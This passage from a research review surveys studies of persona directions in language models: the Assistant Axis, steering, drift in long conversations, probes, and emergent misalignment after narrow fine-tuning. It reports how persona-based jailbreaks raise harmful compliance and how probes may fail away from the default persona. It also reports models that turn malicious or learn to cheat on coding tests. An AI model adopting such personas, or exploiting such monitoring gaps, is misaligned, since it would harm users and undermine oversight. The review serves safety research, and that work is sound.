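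The exact list of roles seems to matter little. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964. The axes from two runs of the paper's own procedure had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with each other.

Language matters much more. When Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages, the cosine between the resulting axis and the English one ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so noise explains little of the difference. In all 30 languages, the default persona lay further from the Assistant end of the English axis than it did in English, and it was generally furthest in languages with little text on the web.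 Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model is closer to role-play in those languages. But the model had no system prompt and no character to play, so some of the shift may reflect the language itself.

### The same axis before post-training

The map appears to exist largely before developers train a model to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's role-play answers through its base model, the version that has had only pre-training, and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Individual role vectors matched at above 0.99. This is weaker evidence, because both models processed identical text and the vectors may still have contained the shared offset. The base model evidently distinguishes the characters when it processes their words, but this doesn't show that it would play them the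 same way.

They also added the axes from chat models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while these completed phrases such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" mentioned friendliness and helpfulness more often. This fits the persona selection model's proposal that post-training refines a character already learned in pre-training.

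### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects a model's identity. They chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, which chat models usually play while still calling themselves an AI. They combined four prompts per role with five questions such as "Who are you?" and ran the 1,000 combinations at several steering strengths.

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to identify as the character in their prompt. Prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but when steered it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones equally often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role. The far end of the axis therefore does not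 correspond to any single character a prompt might request.

Steering along the axis also changes how often models give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested models with 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training by giving the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3–88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kind of question without the character. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly, and steering away raised it slightly.

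Yoo and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a different jailbreak in nine languages. Without steering, Qwen gave clear help with harmful requests 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant with a coefficient of +0.75 lowered the rate to 22.9%, and steering away from it with a coefficient of −0.50 raised the rate to 57.7%.

They steered with both the English axis and each language's own, which also tests how much a low cosine between two axes matters in practice. Averaged over the negative coefficients, the language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English one. The difference is small, but so was the overall effect of steering in this direction. Steering strongly towards the Assistant had a large effect, and the two axes reduced harmful help by similar amounts. Two directions with a low cosine can evidently still have similar effects on one behaviour.

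### Drift in long conversations

A model can also move along the axis without steering or a jailbreak. In each of four domains, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and, with small exceptions, in writing. They moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

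A model's position mostly followed the latest message rather than drifting gradually. The text of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Models can also move back towards the Assistant. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to play a broker of insider information and answer one unethical request after another. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back, after which it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

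The measured position also depends on which tokens researchers use. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) replayed one of these conversations and kept Qwen near the Assistant only while it was writing. While Qwen was reading the user's messages, its position was largely the same as in the original conversation, where it had drifted. The paper suggests that the axis represents the user instead of Qwen during those messages. If so, researchers can infer little about the persona that will reply from a position measured on a user's message.

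Fifteen turns of coding help may also be too few to reveal drift in that domain. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long sessions of models working as coding agents and found that their replies lost some of the helpful-assistant manner. It measured only behaviour, so the position of those models on the axis is unknown.

### From position to harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested the link between position and harm by giving Qwen each of the 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions. They measured the position of each of the 2,750 replies, then continued every conversation with each of 440 harmful questions. They report moderate correlations, from 0.39 to 0.52, between a reply's position and the rate of harmful answers that followed. Position therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate.

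Harmful replies very rarely followed replies near the Assistant end. Further away, the frequency of harmful replies depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Two characters can share a position on one axis and differ in other directions, like A and B in the example above.

Some of those directions may separate good characters from bad ones. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) applied principal component analysis to personas chosen for deception and sycophancy. The first components cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones.

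A correlation does not show that position contributes to harm, since a demon prompt could cause both. Lu and colleagues therefore kept the projection from falling below a threshold while the model answered the jailbreaks. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives the figure as roughly 50%), with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The same procedure along PC1 was less effective. So position is part of the cause, at least for these jailbreaks, but a large share of harmful answers remained. The reduction may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold and layers by their results on these tests.

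### Changing the voice without changing the values

Results for the angel and the demon suggest that moving away from the Assistant has a more predictable effect on how a model speaks than on what it is willing to do. Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured the two separately with Personascope (2026), a set of 30 behavioural tests. Adoption depth measures how fully the model identifies as a character, including when the user asks it to step out of the role. Value drift measures mainly how far its answers to moral questions and harmful requests shift towards harm. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

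They made GPT-4.1 play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, in several ways:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to a tag, with the tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with only the name | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

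The model adopted the Voldemort character more deeply when the prompt gave only the name than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, but its values drifted less than half as much. An instruction to answer in character more than tripled the drift but increased adoption depth by only 0.14. Adoption depth is therefore a poor guide to how harmful the model will be, even for the same model and character.

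Other personas changed the model's voice but hardly changed its behaviour. Spiral, a persona that a short recursive prompt can bring out in GPT-4o, had an adoption depth of 0.81, yet it refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 on two alignment tests. Thor, a persona that appeared in models the UK's AI Security Institute had made misaligned, described itself as a threat-exposing AI. It also refused all 40 requests, though its depth was only 0.51.

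Berczi and colleagues found no case in which value drift was high and adoption depth was low. This might mean that a model has to adopt an identity before its values shift, but nearly all their cases began with an attempt to induce a named character. A model that became harmful without taking on a new name might be such a case.

Curie, the benign character, showed deep adoption and almost no drift, but the tests would not detect a harmless change in values. Most results use eight samples per question. Using a second judge model barely changed the depth scores for Voldemort and lowered the highest drift score from 0.64 to 0.58. The wording of the tests mattered more. One score fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when an open question replaced a leading one, and the published results use the open versions.

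How a persona is induced can reverse which characters are safest. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that, of the personas tested on Llama-3.1-8B, a highly conscientious and agreeable one was the least likely to comply with harmful requests when induced by examples in the prompt, but the most likely when induced by steering.

Personascope does not measure activations, so it cannot show where Spiral or the different Voldemorts would lie on the Assistant Axis. It does help explain the moderate correlation in Lu and colleagues' experiment. If position on the axis mainly reflects whether the model speaks as itself or as someone else, it will predict harm only to the extent that the new character is harmful and the model acts on that character's values.

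### Neighbouring roles and carry-over

Lu and colleagues prompt and steer models that are already trained. They do not train a behaviour into one role and then look for it in nearby roles, so their map provides distances without testing whether those distances predict carry-over. The tagged fine-tuning in Personascope comes closer to such a test. The model spoke as Voldemort when the tag was present and as an assistant when it was absent, which shows that training can confine a persona to a particular prompt. But the experiment does not test whether training on Voldemort changed how the model plays other villains.

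Such a test would also have to specify which distance it uses. Distance from the default persona could help predict how far a behaviour trained into a character spreads to the Assistant, but it is less suitable for predicting spread between two other characters. For example, the angel and the demon are close together on the Assistant Axis, so by that measure alone a behaviour trained into one should readily appear in the other. A centred cosine between their full role vectors would include the directions that separate them, and could predict the opposite.

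## Whether a trait keeps its direction under another persona, prompt or model

Using a sycophancy vector to detect carry-over assumes that sycophancy lies in the same direction whichever character the model plays. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tests this assumption by extracting trait vectors again while the model plays other characters. These vectors differ from the default persona's in ways that are too consistent across traits and personas to be sampling noise alone. The differences are associated with differences in steering and in how well linear probes work. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with fitted weights, to predict something such as whether a reply is deceptive. According to the paper, probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from the default persona, which is when reliable monitoring matters most.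 Only the abstract is available, and it doesn't list the personas or models or report any cosines, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

A trait vector that has changed direction may still be useful. How useful it is depends on what the old and new vectors have in common and what a researcher wants to do with them.

### Low cosines between vectors that still work

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report both cosines and steering effects, but they compare stages of one model's training, not different characters. They obtained their first usable trait vectors after OLMo-3-7B had processed about 0.22% of its pre-training text. The directions may exist earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text showing the trait. Steering towards evil had its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour still had little effect by the end of pre-training.

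Even the earliest vectors from pre-training, whose cosine similarity to the final ones is about 0.3, steer the finished chat model. Later vectors have higher cosines and generally steer it more strongly, as one would expect if similarity predicted steering strength. This is weak evidence, though, because both increase as pre-training goes on.

In a second model, Apertus-8B, greater similarity to the final vector did not ensure that an early vector would work after post-training. Apertus's trait vectors drifted less during the observed part of pre-training than OLMo-3's did, partly because its first available checkpoint came later. But evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model.

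The prompt format also changes a trait's direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from three kinds of text about a character: descriptions of what he would do in a given situation, dialogues and short stories. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another in both models. Noise in the scoring cannot explain this for OLMo-3, because replacing the judge model while keeping the format gave cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. The vectors nevertheless increased evil in formats other than their own. These are the average steering effects, on a scale of 0 to 100:

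| Vector extracted from | OLMo-3, tested on descriptions | On dialogues | On stories | Apertus, tested on descriptions | On dialogues | On stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

In OLMo-3, the story vector affected dialogues more than the dialogue vector did, but the order reversed with the other judge model. In Apertus, the matching vector had the largest effect on each format. The dialogue vector had a quarter of the story vector's effect on stories, while the story vector had 60% of the dialogue vector's effect on dialogues. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference.

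Vectors with a cosine below 0.5 can still have a large part in common, which could explain transfer between them. Suppose that each of the three vectors has length 1 and is the sum of a common part and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles. If each pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.46, which is typical of the OLMo-3 vectors, then each vector has a cosine of √0.46 = 0.68 with the common direction. Steering along any of them therefore moves the activations about two-thirds as far in the common direction as steering along that direction itself.

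The common part may not account for all of the steering effect, however. If it did, a vector computed from the pooled responses to all three formats should steer better, because it should lie closer to the common part. In OLMo-3 the pooled vector had an average effect of 12.4, compared with 12.8 for the description vector. The separate parts also seem to influence what kind of evil appears, which an overall evil score would not show. Steering with the description vector produced more attacks on people who had challenged the speaker, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of moral ideals.

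Changing the angles between vectors can also have little effect on behaviour. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three sets of traits in three model families. Vectors for the Big Five and for Myers-Briggs personality types were almost at right angles, while those in a less systematic set overlapped more. Removing the overlap with Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each vector its projections onto the vectors before it, barely changed behaviour. The less systematic set is the more informative case because the other two had little overlap to remove. The result conflicts with *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, in which forcing vectors to be orthogonal weakened steering considerably.

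Vectors can also transfer between closely related models. The evil vector that Zeng and colleagues took from a less scrupulous version of gpt-oss-20b also worked in the original. The remaining refusals arose in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether steering works on the same traits in other models.

### One direction, opposite preferences

Even a direction that works under every persona can accompany opposite behaviour. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents how much a model favours a task. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which task the model chose to complete, and computed a utility for each task from the choices. They then fitted a linear probe to the activation x at the end of the task prompt:

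predicted utility = w · x + b

The weights w form the "preference vector". It is fitted to choices rather than computed as a difference between two means, so it is not a trait vector. For Gemma's default persona, the vector's predictions correlated at 0.867 with the utilities of held-out tasks.

Gilg and colleagues then applied this probe to other personas. Its predictions for an evil persona correlated at +0.243 with that persona's utilities, even though those utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default persona's. A probe that recorded only what the default persona likes should have done slightly worse than chance. Across all pairs of seven personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

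The probe's scores change because the activations change with the persona, while w stays fixed. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma 500 pairs of harmful and benign requests, each followed by a reply that carried it out. Under the default persona, the probe scored the benign version 4.52 higher on average. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful version 1.15 higher. A probe fitted to another model's representation of the same text still scored the benign version higher, so the reversal seems to reflect what the evil persona values, not just the words in its prompt.

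Steering along this direction also changed Gemma's choices. The researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Across six personas, the chance that Gemma picked a given task rose from about 5% when they steered against it to about 95% when they steered towards it.

By contrast, the vector is only modestly accurate as a monitor. Its correlation with the evil persona's utilities is 0.243, which accounts for only 6% of their variance, compared with 75% for the default persona. A direction can control a persona's choices without predicting them well, because steering makes a large change along the direction, while a probe has to detect whatever small differences are already there.

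Two personas can share a direction without sharing a behaviour. They could use the same preference vector, with a cosine of 1, and place a given task at opposite ends of it. When Gilg and colleagues added the vector in open-ended conversations, the evil persona became more evil, but the default persona did not become measurably more or less evil. Fine-tuning that shifts activations along this vector might therefore affect the two personas differently, though the experiments tested only steering.

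### Reading a trait in unfamiliar settings

A probe can also fail by learning something peculiar to its training data. If most deceptive examples come from role-play and most honest ones from ordinary questions, the probe may detect role-play instead of deception. Mahadik and Skapars tested whether directions computed from characters avoid this problem. They prompted Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. They did the same with five sycophantic and five non-sycophantic roles, and included the default persona in both sets.

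They centred the role vectors, found their principal components and described each new reply by its projections onto the first three. They then compared a probe fitted to these three numbers with one fitted to the raw activation, which contains thousands. Using five datasets on deception and five on sycophancy, they trained probes on each dataset in turn and tested them on the others.

The persona-based probes did better than the raw probes on most pairs of different training and test datasets, especially where the raw probes had transferred poorly. They sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, where a raw probe can benefit from the dataset's peculiarities. Mahadik and Skapars report broadly similar results for Llama 3-8B.

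Using only three numbers could itself improve a probe, since a raw probe has to fit thousands of weights to as few as 84 examples. Mahadik and Skapars therefore also compared their method with projections onto random directions and onto the principal components of the datasets. They conclude that persona vectors are a useful starting point for probes, but some of the comparisons are imprecise because the test sets are small. The smallest has 22 examples, and the sycophancy test sets have at most 40 each.

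The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Raw probes transferred well within each group but poorly between the groups, and the persona components improved transfer between them. Two datasets that share the label "sycophancy" may therefore require quite different directions. Mahadik and Skapars are unsure whether such groups reflect distinct states of the model or their own choice of roles.

They also cite research on truthfulness in which the geometry of probes' directions predicted how well each probe worked in another domain. This directly supports using similarity to predict how well a measurement transfers, but not whether a behaviour carries over. Even if a probe detects deception equally well in a lawyer persona and a poet persona, training the lawyer to deceive might not make the poet deceptive.

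### Comparing persona effects without activations

High similarity can also be misleading when researchers compare behaviour directly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compare fitted coefficients that describe a model's answers, and do not use activations at all. Their prompts describe a person, ask a question and offer two answers, A and B. For a persona prompt P, the model's preference is the log odds

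z(P) = log p(A) − log p(B)

The effect of an attribute is the change in z when one value replaces another, for example when a persona who avoids risk becomes one who accepts it. Let x be this effect in a base model and y the same effect after post-training. A gain g is the multiplier that predicts one from the other:

ŷ = g x

If accepting risk raises the log odds of an answer by 0.5 in the base model and by 1.0 after training, the gain is 2. The simplest prediction, shared scaling, uses one gain for everything. The richer version fits a separate gain for each of 57 attributes in each of three kinds of question, 171 in all. Zhou and colleagues fitted gains on 181 questions and scored the predictions on 45 new ones with

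Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

where both sums are weighted to balance the attributes and questions. One point is 0.01 of Q².

In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of question. Fitting separate gains instead of shared scaling improved the predictions by 3.1 points and reduced the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. Of the seven pairs of base and trained models, only OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 improved clearly once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the fitted gains. Post-training therefore changes persona effects unevenly, but only a small part of that unevenness is predictable.

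To test whether a pattern of gains carries over, Zhou and colleagues keep the gains from one setting and fit only an overall multiplier β in the new one:

ŷ = β g(source) x

Borrowed gains are compared with shared scaling in the new setting and with refitting, which estimates all the gains again. They are useful only if they beat shared scaling, because otherwise the benefit comes from adjusting the overall strength.

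When the wording and examples of the prompt changed, the uncentred correlations between the old and new gains were between 0.97 and 0.99. An uncentred correlation uses the same formula as a weighted cosine. The correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 when each set's own mean was subtracted. Persona vectors are centred differently, by subtracting the average over personas, but both methods are meant to remove a large common component.

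Zhou and colleagues use an example with two gains to show how a high uncentred correlation can mislead. The source has gains of 1.1 and 0.9, and the target has 0.9 and 1.1. Their uncentred correlation is 0.98, even though the source strengthens the effect that the target weakens. If both base effects are 1, shared scaling predicts 1 for each target effect, with a mean squared error of 0.01. Using the source's gains with the best overall multiplier gives an error of about 0.04, four times as large.

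Real prompts produced similar failures. When only the wording changed, refitting beat borrowed gains in all six models tested, and borrowed gains did worse than shared scaling in OLMo-3, Tülu and Llama-3.1. The next table shows the results when both the wording and the examples changed. The correlations are averages over two original prompt templates, and the last column shows how many points the borrowed gains add to shared scaling.

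| Model | Uncentred correlation | Centred correlation | Value of borrowed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.990 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.986 | 0.51 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.974 | 0.46 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.976 | 0.45 | −2.0 |
| Tülu | 0.979 | 0.26 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.988 | 0.23 | −1.5 |

The centred correlation ranks the models by the value of the borrowed gains more accurately than the uncentred one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.43. Six models are too few to establish a difference, though, and swapping the nearly tied OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 would reduce 0.83 to 0.66. Borrowing gains could still result in a loss even when the centred correlation was about 0.5. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictions in the new setting instead of relying on any correlation.

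These failures concern the differences between attributes, and most of an attribute's effect is easier to predict. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts for a single trained model, the effects fitted to the old prompts still gave a Q² of 0.70 to 0.82 after one overall adjustment. Refitting them added 1.5 to 4.6 points. Without the adjustment, the old effects for Qwen3 gave a Q² of only 0.28.

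### Where borrowed gains help

Gains from another model were rarely useful. In 42 transfers between the seven model pairs, borrowed gains did worse than shared scaling 40 times, 29 of them significantly. A version that can shrink the borrowed differences between attributes towards zero had no significant losses, but its median benefit was only 0.03 points. Zhou and colleagues estimate that noise in the source gains typically accounted for about 8% of the shortfall compared with refitting, so measuring the source better would probably not help much.

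A shared base model can help when researchers use one trained model's effects to predict another's. With a single adjustment, these predictions had a median Q² of 0.47. The highest value, 0.70, was between Tülu and Llama-3.1, which share a base model.

Borrowed gains worked better when only the examples in the prompt changed. They improved on shared scaling in four of six models, by up to 2.1 points in Qwen3.5. In Qwen3 they still helped after rewording. With only eight questions per attribute, the flexible version of borrowing usually beat gains updated on the new prompt, but with 64 the updated gains were better in all twelve comparisons.

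Transfer worked most consistently when the persona itself changed. Zhou and colleagues measured 16 psychological, value and emotion attributes with prompts that differed only in which of five countries they placed the person in. Gains fitted on one country improved predictions for the others in all five models tested, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, almost as much as refitting did.

When Zhou and colleagues inserted a trait into a full personal profile, its effect in base models was only 2% to 10% as large as when the prompt described that trait alone. The longer prompt and the trait's position in it may explain part of the reduction. The effects in full profiles are so small that numerical precision can change the results, so a trait's effect in a one-line persona gives little basis for predicting its effect in a complete character.

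## Emergent misalignment and the direction that narrow fine-tunes share

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests made it give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The requests were ordinary, but the answers in the training data contained undisclosed security flaws. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate of misaligned responses at roughly 20% in GPT-4o and just under 5% in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Later studies produced the same effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, finance or extreme sports.

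Fine-tuning a model on faulty code or on bad medical advice has similar effects, though the data are very different. If both push the model's activations in the same direction, that would help explain why the effects are similar. The cosine similarity between a fine-tune's shift and that direction might then predict how broadly the model misbehaves.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for common directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

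a ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how active that feature is. Nearly all the zᵢ are zero for any one activation. Researchers choose a trait before computing its vector, but a sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, and they then work out what each feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

Wang and colleagues' dictionary had 2.1 million features. On 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, they measured how much each feature's average activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 features whose activity had risen strongly, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment.

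The toxic persona feature was the most powerful of the ten. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to adopt a persona. Adding its direction to GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

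The change in this feature separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one, but it was a weaker guide to how misaligned a model would be. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests, which became more deceptive but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. A rise in the feature is therefore a useful early warning, but it can occur without broad misbehaviour.

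Different datasets also activated different combinations of features. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, and the resulting models gave more satirical or absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, so that feature cannot account for everything these models do.

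In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report similar results for four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from a pre-training corpus for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that the model learns such characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because they make the harmful training answers more probable.

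Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, fitted one dictionary to a model before and after fine-tuning and designed it to pick out the differences. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, training on medical, financial or extreme sports advice consistently produced two main features. One increased misaligned answers, even when the researchers added it to the original model. The other controlled refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made the model comply with harmful ones. The misalignment feature's effects varied with the training topic. The feature from financial advice led to risky financial suggestions in unrelated conversations, and the one from extreme sports advice led to a dismissive attitude to safety. The one from medical advice often produced financial or generally harmful suggestions instead of medical ones.

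### One direction or several

A more direct test of a shared direction is to take it from one misaligned model and remove it from another. Wang and colleagues describe a parallel study by Soligo and others that did this. Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's mean activation on aligned responses from its mean on misaligned ones, much as one computes a trait vector. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. To remove a direction v̂ of length 1, researchers subtract each activation's projection onto it:

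h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

Drake and Eberstadt got a different result with Qwen2.5-32B. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time, and removing its own direction reduced this to 9.8%. Removing a random direction or the direction found in models trained on insecure code did not have this effect.

Both results are possible if some pairs of directions overlap much more than others. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations one unit along v, and researchers remove another direction u whose cosine with v is c. This leaves v − cu, whose component along v is 1 − c². Removing u therefore eliminates 64% of the movement along v if the cosine is 0.8, but only 9% if it is 0.3.

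Drake and Eberstadt used whitened cosines to measure the overlap between the directions from four datasets. Whitening rescales the activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 in their first number and by 1 in their second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a raw cosine of 0.98, mostly because of the first number. Dividing each number by its typical variation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

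Whitening reduced the cosine between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened cosine between any two datasets was 0.27, for insecure code and medical advice, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated training on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between training runs explains little of the difference between datasets.

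These cosines don't predict how broadly the models misbehave. In the table below, the average cosine is the mean of a dataset's whitened cosines with the other three datasets, and the rates are for full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Average cosine | Loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 21.7% | 0.16 | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 13.9% | 0.06 | 0.130 |
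| Extreme sports advice | 6.4% | 0.08 | 0.106 |
| Insecure code | 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.004 |

The Spearman correlation between the first two columns of numbers is only 0.2. Insecure code has the second-highest overlap with the other datasets and the lowest rate of misalignment. How harmful the training data look predicts misalignment no better, since independent ratings rank extreme sports advice as the most harmful.

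The loss slope does rank the datasets correctly. It measures how much the error on the training data changes when researchers push the trained model's activations along the misalignment direction. A large slope means the model relies on that direction to fit the data. But a random ranking of four datasets would be correct 1 time in 24, and each measurement comes from a single training run. The slope was also small for medical advice in Qwen2.5-7B, although about 24% of that model's answers were misaligned. The slopes in the table come from finished models, so they cannot replace a forecast made before training.

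### How consistent the misaligned persona is

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets describe themselves differently, which suggests that the datasets don't all lead to the same malicious character. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system.

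Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the security and legal models were about as harmful as the medical, financial and sports models. Judged by the worst of ten answers to each question, the security model gave harmful answers to 97% of questions and the legal model to 92%, compared with 87% to 93% for the other three.

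The models also differed in which answers they identified as their own. When shown one of its very harmful answers beside a harmless alternative, the financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time, while the insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, but the difference was smaller.

In a preliminary analysis of activations, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly orthogonal to the direction for how misaligned the model rated itself. Classifiers for harmful behaviour and for self-rating both worked across the fine-tuned models. The six models may therefore share a direction for harmful behaviour but differ in their position along the direction for self-description. Measuring cosine similarity with the harm direction alone would miss this difference.

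Some misaligned models may not have a stable character. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that most of the misaligned models it tested gave varied and inaccurate accounts of their identity, often naming the wrong developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code seemed to be an exception, but it showed the same instability when asked to answer in the form of a Python string.

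*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that training on harmful data can also weaken the distinctions between prompted characters. The affected models gave more extreme ratings on questionnaires and answered less consistently when playing the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the representations of prompted personas varied along fewer effective dimensions after misalignment training than in the original model or a model trained on benign data. Distances between personas measured before training may therefore no longer hold afterwards, so forecasts of carry-over based on them may be unreliable.

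### The same data with two training methods

The cosine between a fine-tune's shift and the misalignment direction also depends on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that leaves the original weights W fixed and trains a small addition to them:

W + BA

The matrices B and A are narrow, and their shared inner dimension, the rank r, limits the directions in which the addition can move a layer's output. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the addition changes the output by b(a · x). Every input x moves the output along the same line, and only the amount differs. Higher ranks allow different inputs to move the output in different directions.

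Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with both methods. They computed the misalignment direction from misaligned and aligned responses, then measured its cosine similarity with the drift, the change in mean activation on a fixed set of prompts.

| Method | Cosine of drift with misalignment direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
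| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The cosines come from single training runs. Over repeated runs, rank-32 LoRA gave 3.4% misaligned answers, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. The direction was estimated from LoRA models, which could favour LoRA in the comparison, although Drake and Eberstadt used held-out data for the estimate.

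Within this experiment, the cosine ranks the four methods perfectly. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it relies on a malicious persona the model already has. Full fine-tuning can learn the skill directly. Consistent with this, insecure coding generally became more common at higher ranks while broad misalignment fell. They also tested snapshots of the fully fine-tuned model during training and found no early period of misalignment that later training removed.

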